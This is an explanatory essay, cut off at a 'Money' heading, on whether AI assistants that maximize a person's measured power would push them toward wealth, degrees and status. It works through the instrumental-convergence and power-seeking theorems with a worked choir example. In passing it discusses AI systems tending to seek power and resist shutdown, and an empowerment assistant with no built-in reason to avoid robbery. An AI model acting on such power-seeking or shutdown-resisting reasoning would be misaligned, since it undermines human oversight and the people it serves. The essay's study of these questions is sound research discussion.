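# Would an AI assistant that maximizes a person's power steer them toward wealth, credentials and status?

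## Assistants that raise a person's power, and the worry about money, degrees and status

An empowerment-maximizing assistant is an AI system that acts to raise some measure of a person's power without using the person's actual goals. Power here means roughly the ability to bring about whatever the person might want. Researchers have built small versions for simulated robots, video games and computer programming. They usually present the approach as an alternative to an assistant that first works out the person's goals and then helps with them.

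Money, degrees, connections, status and health help with many aims. An assistant that raises people's power in general might therefore push everyone toward these same goods, whatever each person cares about. Whether this happens depends on how the assistant measures power and what it can do to raise it.

### Ends, and the means that serve most of them

A final end is something a person wants for its own sake, as a woman might want to keep her village choir alive. Her end is also particular, because most other people don't have it. Sheet music and money are both means to it, but only money is a convergent instrumental good, which means it helps with most possible ends.

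The vocabulary comes from work on what advanced AI systems might do for themselves. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will, among other tendencies, seek to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts this. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's human example is filing a tax return. Nobody has a drive to file one, but most adults have reason to, because not filing causes trouble that interferes with many of their other goals.

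People gather resources far beyond their biological needs, and Bostrom attributed much of this to social motives such as status, friends and influence. But he also noted limits to what is worth acquiring. Learning takes time and effort, much knowledge is irrelevant to a given person's goals, and people can often rely on someone else's expertise. An agent without easy ways to turn raw resources into something useful may gain too little from accumulating more to justify the effort. So something can help with most goals without being worth the effort of acquiring it for most of them.

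### Guessing the goal, or doing without it

A goal-inferring assistant forms beliefs about what the person wants and acts on them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave a standard formal description of this design. A human and a robot play a cooperative game in which both receive payoffs set by the human's reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the human wants them. The robot does not know that function at the start, so playing well includes the human teaching and the robot learning. Researchers now call these assistance games.

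A robot that infers a person's goal can guess wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a goal-inferring robot concludes that they want door B and opens that one. A robot that raises the person's control over their surroundings opens both B and C and lets the person choose. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person to fit through, or D, which leads to the same place as C. In another example, a person faces a hallway full of heavy objects, and the robot can either carry the person along it or clear a path. Du and colleagues prefer clearing the path. They accept that goal inference works better when the list of candidate goals is short and contains the right one.

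Guessing a person's goals is harder still because, as *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out, people often act against their own goals, do not know what those goals are, or change their minds. Bostrom gives an example of changing preferences in which someone deciding whether to have a child does not much like children now but expects to love the child for its own sake later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers which set of preferences an assistant should serve in such cases. It also finds that common training practices can reward an AI system for influencing what its users want, so assistants that infer goals can also steer people.

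There is still a case for having AI systems infer people's goals. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, want AI systems at work to keep an explicit, lasting record of their users' goals. But they describe human goals as partly hidden even from the people who have them, arranged in layers from small tasks to broad aspirations, and always shifting. They conclude that inference alone cannot produce a complete picture, and propose that the system suggest possible goals for the person to endorse, correct or reject.

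An empowerment-maximizing assistant does not guess a person's goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026) take this approach furthest in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their robot is not given anyone's actual goals and does not estimate them. It uses a large set of goals people might have and a model of how people would behave if they had them. Heitzig and Potham cite arguments that goals change and that observers cannot reliably identify them. They also have a political motive, the concern that automated decisions will gradually take power away from people.

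*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defends this kind of assistant by comparing it to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions and flourish without fixing the best outcome in advance. The comparison also supports the worry, because parents who want to keep a child's options open are the most likely to recommend a solid degree and a well-paid job.

A similar ambiguity appears in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, in which Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to help programmers without inferring what they were trying to write. The assistant fills in the predictable stretches of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. They write that empowerment favours "broadly useful actions that are helpful for the most people". This is an advantage for routine code, but it may serve a person poorly if their aims are unlike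 most people's.

### How to put a number on a person's power

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure that gave these assistants their name in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted one measure that could guide any animal or robot, so that designers would not have to write a new one for every task. They started from measures that each fit a single case, such as the sugar concentration around a bacterium, the social status of a chimpanzee, and the money in a person's bank account. They argued that all three provide options. Sugar lets the bacterium live longer and reach more places, status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. They drew the same lesson from the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves is on average better off.

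Money and status were among the cases that the empowerment measure was meant to unify from the start. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv suggested, as a rule of thumb, that someone who does not know what to do should choose actions that lead to higher status and to more power, money and control. This rule does not apply to the woman with the choir, because she knows what she wants to do. It also concerned an agent choosing for itself, without an assistant.

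Their definition treats the link between an agent's actions and what happens afterwards as a communication channel. The input is a sequence of actions, and the output is a later state of the world. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, which is the most information, in bits, that the actions can carry into the later state. It is written as the maximum of I(A; S), the information that the actions A and the later state S share, over all ways of choosing the actions. In the 2005 papers, S is what the agent's sensors register of the world, while later work often uses the state itself.

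An agent with a hundred possible actions that all produce the same result has zero bits of empowerment, while an agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable results has one bit. Suppose a walker on an open square grid can move in one of four directions or stand still at each step. After one step it can be in any of 5 cells, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. After two steps it can be in any of 13 cells, which gives about 3.7 bits. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach. Chance lowers empowerment, and it falls to zero if a coin toss decides where the walker ends up regardless of the move.

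That calculation doesn't take into account whether any of the results is worth having, but a second measure does. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, with money as an everyday example. A situation's score is how well an agent could do from there if it acted as well as possible, averaged over every possible goal. This is called the average attainable value. Turner and colleagues call their version POWER, which leaves out whatever the agent gets just for being where it already is.

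Suppose that a possible goal gives each place a random value between 0 and 1. Someone stuck in one place gets 1/2 on average. Someone who can choose between two places takes the better one, and the average rises to 2/3. With three places it is 3/4, and with ten it is 10/11. Each extra option raises the average by less than the one before.

The average depends on how much weight each possible goal gets. Turner and colleagues show that if all the weight is on a goal that only a dead end satisfies, the dead end gets the highest score. Likewise, if all the weight is on the choir's survival, the woman's best situation is one in which the choir survives. If all goals have equal weight, the choir's survival is one of an enormous number of possible goals, and her caring about it makes no difference to the score.

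*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, cites empowerment and power in Turner's sense to explain what it means for a user to be able to shape the future. Heitzig and Potham use a third measure, goal-attainment power, which counts the effective number of possible goals a person can reach, on a logarithmic scale. Someone who is certain to reach whichever of eight goals they choose has three bits of it.

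Time enters through the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a result counts if it comes one period later. Let the period be a year. With a discount factor of 0.5, a result next year counts half as much as the same result today, and a degree that takes four years counts about 0.06 of its full value. With a factor of 0.99 the degree counts 0.96. An impatient measure will hardly register slow investments in general-purpose goods, while a patient one counts them almost in full. (Klyubin and colleagues used a fixed number of steps instead, which has a cruder version of the same effect.)

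Patience matters because the main theoretical guarantee about empowerment assumes it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that increasing a person's empowerment, in a version computed from their actual behavior, raises a lower bound on their average reward. The proof assumes that later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones (a discount factor close to 1), that every state stays reachable, and that possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The average is taken over those possible goals, which the paper says can also be read as the goals of different people. It can therefore rise while someone with an unusual goal does worse.

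### The argument in four premises

The worry about money, degrees and status now comes apart into four claims.

1. Some goods help with most of the ends a person might have.
2. Measures of a person's power rise with those goods.
3. An assistant that maximizes such a measure would steer the person toward them.
4. This would cost the person particular ends.

"Steer" can mean acting on the person's behalf, selecting the options they see, giving them advice, or shaping what they value. The conclusion depends on all four premises, and any one of them could be false even if the other three are true.

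The first claim is better supported for money than for degrees and status. A medical degree helps someone who wants to practise medicine but does little for someone who wants to farm. Some goals, such as making peace with a brother, may require none of these things. People's actual goals are also not an even sample of all possible goals, so something could help with most possible goals and still do little for the ones people commonly have.

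As for the second premise, a measure of power can only reflect what its model of the world contains. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on their grid that the walker could push. The walker's empowerment over five steps rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 near the box, because the walker now controlled the box's position as well as its own. When the walker's sensor did not detect the box, the score stayed at 5.93 everywhere. An assistant whose model leaves out bank balances would likewise calculate no gain in power from a larger balance, unless the money changed something else in the model.

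Advocates of empowerment sometimes accept the third premise. Jacob Cannell, in the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, expects such systems to help people attain wealth, health, status and influence, and sees this as a benefit. But the effect depends largely on what the assistant can do. A program that only completes lines of code can't steer anyone toward a law degree. People may also ignore the advice. Molinaro and colleagues cite a study in which participants were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-generated ones, even when the AI-generated goals were equally relevant and better formulated.

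The fourth premise fails whenever the general good takes little time or effort to get, or ends up serving the particular end. If an assistant finds the woman a tax refund, for example, she can spend it on the choir. But if it talks her into a four-year degree in another city, she will miss rehearsals, and the choir may fold before she earns the salary that could have helped save it.

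## What the power-seeking theorems prove, and what they say about people

The first premise, that some goods help with most of the ends a person might have, has more mathematical support than the other three. The best-known support is a theorem by Turner and colleagues, who wanted to clarify a dispute over whether a highly capable AI system would tend to seek power or whether people who expect this are reading human ambition into it. Applying their theorem to a woman with a choir takes several steps, and some of them don't hold.

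### From a decision process to "most goals"

The theorem concerns a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. The model lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A goal assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent collects whenever it is in that state. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent knows how this world works and always follows the best plan for its goal.

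Their formula for POWER, their version of average attainable value, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the present state, γ is the discount factor and R(s) is the reward for being in s. V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent collects from s onwards if it acts as well as possible, and E is the weighted average over possible goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent can no longer affect. The total grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient (as γ approaches 1), so the fraction in front converts it into an average reward per period.

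For example, an agent stuck permanently in a state with reward r collects r/(1 − γ) in total. Subtracting the first r and multiplying by the fraction (1 − γ)/γ gives r, whatever the discount factor. Averaged over goals, this is 1/2, the same as for the person stuck in one place, and a free choice between two places again gives 2/3. If the agent can visit the second place but has to come straight back, a very patient agent scores about 0.58, so a temporary option adds less than a lasting one.

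All these figures depend on the weights. Turner and colleagues use symmetry to prove a result that holds for any weights. Suppose a roomy situation contains a copy of a cramped one, meaning that after some relabelling of states, the agent can do from the roomy situation everything it could do from the cramped one. If the cramped situation is better for some goal, swapping the rewards between each state and its copy produces a goal for which the roomy situation is better. No two goals turn into the same goal under this swap, so each goal that favours the cramped situation has its own partner that favours the roomy one. Therefore, among all the goals that result from shuffling one set of rewards over the states, at least as many favour the roomy situation as favour the cramped one.

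In the theorem, "most reward functions" refers to a count of the shuffled versions of a goal. Turner and colleagues compare it to a vote in which each version has one ballot and the situation with more options never loses. They add in a footnote that some versions may be more likely than others in practice, which the count doesn't take into account.

The same reasoning applies to actions. If an agent must choose between two branches that never meet again, and one contains a copy of the other, then that one is the best choice for most goals at any discount factor. A looser condition is enough for an agent with unlimited patience, because only the range of places where it can end up matters. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. Moving into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while the other moves keep thousands of possible endings within reach, so staying alive is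 best for most goals. They note that most of these goals don't resemble the game's actual score.

Money does not appear in any of the results. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources, extrapolating from their theorems about options.

### One outcome against three

Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to one final outcome, and the right path leads to a room with three doors, each with a different final outcome behind it. Only the final outcome matters, and the delay in reaching it is negligible. If the values of the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the right path is better for three quarters of goals.

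Shuffling gives the same answer without any probabilities. Let the four outcomes be worth 10, 4, 2 and 1 in some order. There are 24 orders, of which 6 put the 10 on the left and 18 put it behind one of the doors. (The general theorem guarantees only that the right path doesn't lose the vote. The exact share comes from this particular case.)

Each extra outcome the agent can reach adds less value than the one before. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n outcomes is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so going from one outcome to three adds 0.25 and going from three to six adds only 0.11. If making each outcome reachable also took time or effort worth 0.02, the agent would do best to stop at six. An assistant that considered only the value of the best available outcome would keep adding more.

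Extra options have drawbacks, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, names two that apply to people as much as to machines. Choosing among more options takes more deliberation, so wanting a short, curated list isn't irrational. Having more choices than other people can also breed resentment and damage relationships.

An option is also worth little to someone who can't find it. Turner and colleagues point out that some plan has the reader picking the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the same point about the keystrokes that would give anyone billions in cryptocurrency. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues replace the perfect planner with an agent that knows only some of the routes through its world. The world has five final outcomes, two of which require actions that the agent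 would almost never find by chance. If each outcome's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that moves at random gets 0.5 on average, one that can find three outcomes gets 0.75, and one that can find all five gets 0.83. The agent that can find three does better to head for a place with two outcomes it can find than for a place with three outcomes when it can find only one of them. POWER therefore overstates how much a person's prospects improve when advice opens ten careers to her but she knows how to enter only two.

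The theorem's results also depend on what counts as one outcome. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses this to object to the theorem's most alarming application, that AI systems would tend to resist shutdown. The theorem yields that result because the model represents shutdown as a single dead end. Thorstad replaces the dead end with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is the best choice for most goals. Defenders of the argument could accept this, but then engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same, but then counting states tells us little about what agents will do.

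The choir example has the same problem. If the choir's survival counts as one outcome on the left path, against three outcomes on the right, the left path is best for a quarter of goals. If ten possible concert programmes are counted as separate outcomes instead, the left path is best for ten goals in every thirteen, even though nothing in the woman's life has changed.

### Predicting power-seeking, and using power as a stand-in

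Turner and colleagues' result predicts which option an agent acting for itself will probably choose in certain decisions, even when its goal is unknown. The worry about assistants doesn't depend on this prediction, because an empowerment-maximizing assistant seeks the person's power by design. For designers of such an assistant, the theorem is instead a reason to think that power is a good stand-in for goals they don't know.

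Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) make this step explicitly in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*. They ask how one agent can help another without knowing its goals, and their answer starts from instrumental convergence. If agents with all sorts of goals want to keep many future states within reach, then a helper that gives another agent more states it can reach will probably be useful to it. They cite the theorem as theoretical support but concede that it gives no guarantee for any one agent.

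In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell takes the argument much further, writing that for long-term planning "the detailed variation in individual values becomes irrelevant". Cannell also argues that the values that depart most from empowerment are the most likely to change over time, so building them into a powerful system could be disastrous. On this view, the assistant does what people would do for themselves if they were selfish or planned far enough ahead.

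The stand-in argument is sound, almost trivially, for an assistant that knows nothing about the person. Average attainable value is what a capable person could expect to get if their goal were drawn from the pool of possible goals using the weights in the formula. If those weights match what the assistant believes about the person, then raising the average is the best it can do for them. The argument is weak when the assistant weights all goals equally, because that ignores what it knows about the person, and it nearly always knows something.

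A little knowledge of what the woman wants can reverse this ranking. Suppose the left path leads to the choir's survival and the right path leads to the room with three doors. With equal weights, the left path scores 0.5 and the right path 0.75. Now suppose the assistant assigns probability p to the choir's survival being worth 1 to her and each of the other outcomes being worth 0.4, and otherwise treats her goal as a random draw. The left path is then worth p + 0.5(1 − p) and the right path 0.4p + 0.75(1 − p), so the left path scores higher when p is above about 0.29. If the assistant has heard her mention the choir every week for a year, its p should be well above that.

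The calculation assumes that p is well calibrated. A system that is overconfident in its guesses may do better with equal weights. In Du and colleagues' example, the robot that opens the wrong one of four doors is overconfident in this way.

The two uses of the theorem also differ when goals are random, because the action that leads to more POWER can be the wrong one for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct a small world in which one action leads to a place with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a place with a POWER of 2/3. The first place gives access to every final outcome that the second does, and more, yet the action that leads to it is best for only a third of goals. For the rest it is a detour. The first place still has more POWER because POWER is an average over goals, which reflects how much goals gain as well as how many of them do. A degree can be a detour in the same way if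 it leaves open everything a person could have done without it and adds a few professions, but most people who take it would have reached what they wanted sooner another way.

Even when something would be useful to an agent, getting it may take more time or effort than it is worth, as Bostrom also noted. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow pursue various ends, but Gallow isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to Gallow than the wealth. Thorstad separates the claim that something would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow if there were no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law.

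An assistant can do much of the work of getting rich, which removes part of Gallow's objection. But the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank are part of a person's goals, which an empowerment-maximizing assistant doesn't use. The assistant therefore has no reason to avoid robbery unless its designers limit how it may raise a person's power, or its model predicts that robbery would leave the person with fewer options.

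### A person's goals are not random draws

Thorstad's deepest objection is to shuffling itself. An agent acts on the goals it has, not rearranged versions of them, so we can learn about the agent from the rearranged versions only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. In Thorstad's example, helping an old lady across the street has a value of 1 and robbing her has a value of −100. Swapping the numbers makes robbery the better choice, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad had an even chance of growing up a robber. If blackmail and murder are also options, the great majority of arrangements favour some crime, but the extra options don't make Thorstad much more likely to commit one.

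Thorstad is arguing about whether AI systems would seize power over humanity, and there one can reply that engineers poorly understand how training produces a machine's goals. This reply is much weaker for people, because upbringing, biology and culture produce human goals, and produce some of them repeatedly. An equal-weights measure gives the choir woman's actual values no more weight than a shuffled version in which she might be indifferent to her children and devoted to the position of a parked car.

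Gallow uses decision theory to study an agent whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts with different consequences, such desires are exactly as likely to favour one act as the other. Gallow does find that a rational agent with random desires leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. The last of these agrees with the case of the three doors. But Gallow finds no separate tendency to acquire resources. On this account, random desires generally favour money only where it brings more choices later.

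A fair objection is that convergence depends on whether the best plan includes getting money more often than not, rather than on the even split between two acts. That could be true even if any two particular plans were evenly matched. If earning some money first makes a thousand further plans possible, the best plan will often be one of the thousand. The objection therefore depends on how many plans money makes possible and what it takes to get it, and neither follows from the randomness of goals.

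Human goals are not random. Most people want shelter, food, medical care and some security for their families, and in most places money buys these things. Money may therefore help more with actual human goals than with random ones. But human goals may equally tend towards things that money buys badly, such as being on good terms with a brother. The claim that money helps with most human ends is about people and their economies, so the evidence for it has to come from studying them rather than from the theorems.

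### What gathering resources uses up

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) comes closer to modeling money than the work of Turner and colleagues does, because its model includes resources. The model divides the world into regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total value. Extra resources never make the agent worse off, because it can always leave them unused.

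Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan includes gathering resources when three conditions hold. First, the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where it gathers them. Second, gathering eventually returns at least the resources it uses, as a solar panel returns the energy that went into making it. Third, the new resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Another theorem relaxes the first condition, so the agent may care about the region as long as the most it could lose there is less than what it gains elsewhere.

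They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits and the agent's goal is to have as many ones as possible in certain regions. The agent can burn a bit, permanently spoiling it, to gain a unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to flip another bit. As long as enough bits in other regions still need flipping, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region that doesn't count toward its goal. In regions that do count, it may still burn a less valuable bit to set a more valuable one.

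The regions could be parts of a person's week. Say the woman's rehearsal evenings are worth at most 5 to her, and she could work paid overtime then instead. If the money would improve the rest of her life by 8, every best plan in this model gives up at least some rehearsal time for overtime. If it would improve the rest by 3 and she would lose the full 5, the best plan keeps the evenings for rehearsal. The answer depends on how much she cares about the evenings. An assistant that doesn't use her goals can't make this comparison. If it values the evenings only for the options they give her, it treats her as someone who doesn't care about singing, and for such a person every best plan gathers resources.

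So the formal work on resources supports the fourth premise, about costs, as well as the first. But it assigns value only to the final state, so thirty years of singing followed by the choir's closure would count the same as thirty years without singing. The original empowerment measure has a similar limitation, because it leaves out what the agent passes through on the way to the later state. Turner and colleagues give an example of two situations with identical empowerment at every horizon, although in one the agent can choose both a good stopover and a good destination, while in the other it has to trade one against the other. POWER distinguishes the two situations because it adds up rewards along the whole path.

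### A degree or savings

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, carefully defends convergence but also sets a clear limit on it. The paper uses decision trees that end in final outcomes, rather than assuming that an agent collects rewards step by step. An agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Tarsney makes only three weak assumptions about the agent's unknown goal: any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as any reshuffling of it, no assignment is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

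On these assumptions, if one position offers every lottery that another does and some besides, an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose it. If the first position extends the other's range in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and will even accept some risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that more of an all-purpose resource such as money could have this effect, by raising the chance of success whatever the agent is trying to do, but calls the connection rather tenuous because the assumption that money helps with literally any end is a considerable idealization.

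A windfall comes fairly close to the ideal, because the recipient can do everything she could do before and a bit more. Tarsney acknowledges that most decisions aren't like that, because each option closes off something that another leaves open. Paying tuition, for example, gains a person a degree but uses up savings. Neither the degree nor the savings gives her every option the other would, so the theorems about larger ranges don't apply. Tarsney expects convergence to predict much less in a world where nobody can get near absolute power and where pursuing power rules out attractive alternatives, "like a quiet, carefree, private life", and people choosing between a degree and savings are in that situation.

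Tarsney proves that, for agents whose goals are unknown, no complete ranking can reliably order the options that these comparisons leave unranked. The proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With the first kind, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. With the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving it a probability of 1/4.

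Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can either rule one out or raise one's chance to 1 in 4, with the rest equally likely in both cases. An agent that is easy to please, and finds nine of the outcomes perfect and one worthless, should rule out the worthless one. That guarantees a perfect result, whereas boosting a perfect outcome would leave a 1 in 12 chance of the worthless one. An agent that is hard to please, and values only one outcome, should boost that outcome to 1 in 4, because ruling out another would give it only a 1 in 9 chance. Tarsney's assumptions don't determine which kind of agent is more common, or therefore which kind of control is more power.

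Savings and a degree can differ in a similar way. Savings mainly protect against the worst outcomes, such as eviction or an unpaid hospital bill, while a degree in a particular field raises the chance of one career the person wants. Someone who will be happy only as a veterinarian therefore has more use for the degree than for the savings, and the reverse is true of someone who would be content in most lines of work.

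A numerical measure of power still has to rank one option above the other, and different measures rank them differently. In Tarsney's case with ten outcomes, average attainable value with uniform random goals is about 0.545 for striking out an outcome and 0.568 for boosting one. Empowerment in the technical sense reverses the order, at about 0.152 bits for striking out and 0.133 for boosting. To the extent that saving is like striking out an outcome and a degree is like boosting one, an assistant built on the first measure would recommend the degree to everyone, and one built on the second would recommend saving to everyone. The differences are small, but a maximizer would act on them, even though they don't depend on anything about the person asking.

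How much a choice affects a person's power depends partly on whether they can undo it. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from each of two states to the other in one certain step, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, for rewards between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An assistant that maximizes POWER with a discount factor that high would therefore have little reason to push someone toward either of two options they could easily switch between. This bound doesn't cover a degree, because a student can't easily recover the four years and the tuition fees.

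## How money, degrees, connections and health score on measures of power

The argument's second premise is that measures of a person's power rise with money, degrees, connections, status and health. The researchers who developed empowerment had money and status in mind from the start, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) also lists staying healthy among the drives the measure should unify. Salge, Glackin and Polani begin *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Most people would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than imprisoned. Salge and colleagues explain all these preferences as a wish to be prepared.

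That explains why someone would want a measure that rises with money, but a given formula may not do so. The score depends on both the formula and the model of the person's world, and small changes to either can make a degree score higher than a salary, or singing in a choir score higher than both.

### The two formulas

Channel capacity, the original measure of empowerment, is

Empowerment = max over p(a) of [ H(S) − H(S | A) ]

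Here A is the person's sequence of actions, S is the later state of the world, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each possible sequence. H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, for someone who doesn't know which sequence the person chose. H(S | A) is the uncertainty left for someone who does know. The difference between them measures how much the person's choice determines the later state. The formula uses the p(a) that makes this difference largest, so, as Salge and colleagues point out, it describes what the person could do and doesn't predict what they will do.

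A light switch that works nine times in ten and does the opposite the tenth time gives a person 0.53 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for a switch that always works. If the person chooses on or off by tossing a coin, the light is equally likely to be on or off, so H(S) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the person's choice can predict the light with 90% confidence, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The difference is 0.53 bits.

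Heitzig and Potham define goal-attainment power as

Power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)²

The sum runs over a list of possible goals. C(s, g) is the person's attainment for goal g. This is the probability that they would reach g from situation s if they had that goal, discounted for delay. The assistant estimates it from its model of how people behave, including their mistakes. It then squares each attainment, adds up the squares and takes the logarithm to get a number of bits. The sum of the squares is the effective number of goals within the person's reach.

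Squaring the probability of attaining each outcome makes reliable success count for more. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The certain outcomes give 1 + 1 = 2. The coin tosses offer four outcomes, each attainable with probability 1/2, and these probabilities also add up to 2 without squaring. With squaring, they add up to only 1, so the person has zero bits of power instead of one.

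Heitzig and Potham require only an exponent above 1 in their axioms, but they argue for 2, partly from symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits of power. If chance alone picks the outcome, with equal probabilities, an exponent of 2 gives minus log₂ k bits, which is just as far below zero.

### Ana's three options

The woman with the village choir, here called Ana, can lead the choir (A), take a management degree (B) or take a better-paid job in the city (C). The assistant's list contains ten possible goals, including the choir's survival. The attainments below are invented.

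If Ana leads the choir, her attainment is 0.9 for the choir and 0.2 for each of the nine other goals. With the degree it is 0.4 for the choir, 0.7 for four goals that management training helps with, and 0.2 for the remaining five. With the job it is 0.3 for the choir and 0.5 for each of the other nine, because money helps a little with all of them. The sums of squares are:

- A: 0.81 + 9 × 0.04 = 1.17, or 0.23 bits
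- B: 0.16 + 4 × 0.49 + 5 × 0.04 = 2.32, or 1.21 bits
- C: 0.09 + 9 × 0.25 = 2.34, or 1.23 bits

Ana wants the choir to survive, but the option that gives it a 90% chance has the lowest score. An assistant that maximized this score would favour the job, which gives the choir a 30% chance. The degree scores almost as high as the job, and a slightly different estimate would put it first.

Choosing the job over the choir lowers the choir's term in the formula's sum by 0.72, but raises each of the nine other terms by 0.21, or 1.89 altogether. The formula gives Ana's own goal the same weight as each of the other nine, so moderate gains on goals she doesn't have outweigh a large loss on hers.

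The choir also comes last on two other measures. If each possible goal is worth 1 when reached and 0 otherwise, average attainable value equals average attainment, which is 0.27 for the choir, 0.42 for the degree and 0.48 for the job. Channel capacity also depends on what happens when Ana fails. If every failed attempt leaves her in the same state, it is about 1.16 bits for the choir and 1.61 bits each for the degree and the job.

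These scores describe Ana's power after an irreversible choice. Until she chooses, she can pick the best option for whichever goal she might have, which gives a sum of 4.02, or about 2 bits. Choosing any of the three options lowers her power, so an assistant that considered only her present score would have her put off the decision. As with POWER, the scores would be much closer together if she could easily switch between the options later.

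### Timing, the list of goals and the exponent

The ranking changes easily. The table shows the sums after one change at a time, with the highest in bold.

| Change to the example | Choir (A) | Degree (B) | City job (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 2.32 | **2.34** |
| Degree's four goals come three years later, discount factor 0.9 | 1.17 | 1.40 | **2.34** |
| The same delay, discount factor 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.87 | **2.34** |
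| Choir goal listed as ten distinct goals | **8.46** | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Exponent 3 instead of 2 | 0.80 | **1.48** | 1.15 |
| Exponent 6 instead of 2 | **0.53** | 0.48 | 0.14 |

A three-year delay cuts an attainment of 0.7 to 0.51 with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, and to 0.36 with a factor of 0.8. The degree scores lower than the choir if the factor is below about 0.86. This doesn't help Ana, because the job still scores higher than both. But if she also had to save for three years before her wages helped with the nine other goals, a factor of 0.8 would reduce the job's sum to 0.68 and the choir would come first. Discounting favours the choir only if the alternatives are slower. A delay that affected every goal and option equally would not change the ranking, which is one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms.

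How designers list the goals matters even more, as it did when the choir's concert programmes counted as separate outcomes. If ten distinct goals all depend on the choir's survival, the choir scores far ahead, and three would be enough to put it first. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the score can be distorted and manipulated when some goals come in many more versions than others, or are much broader. As an alternative, they suggest treating every possible state in the model as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But then the result depends on how finely the model divides up the world. If a model included thirty kinds of office job and one kind of choir, the jobs would count as thirty goals and the choir as one. In their 2025 paper, they had decided against using single end states as goals, partly because such a list would behave badly when someone refined the model.

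Some researchers hope to derive the list of possible goals from what large language models have learned about people in general. Careers have many more standard names than the things people do in a village choir, so a list made this way could well favour careers. Designers could correct for this by giving some goals more weight, but they would have to decide which goals deserve it.

The assistant's recommendation also depends on the exponent. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) notes that small exponents favour many moderate attainments and large ones favour a few high attainments. In Ana's case, the job ranks first with an exponent of 2, the degree with 3 and the choir with 6. All three exponents satisfy the axioms. An exponent of 6 would be an odd choice, but 3 wouldn't be, and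 changing from 2 to 3 is enough to switch the recommendation from the job to the degree.

### Money

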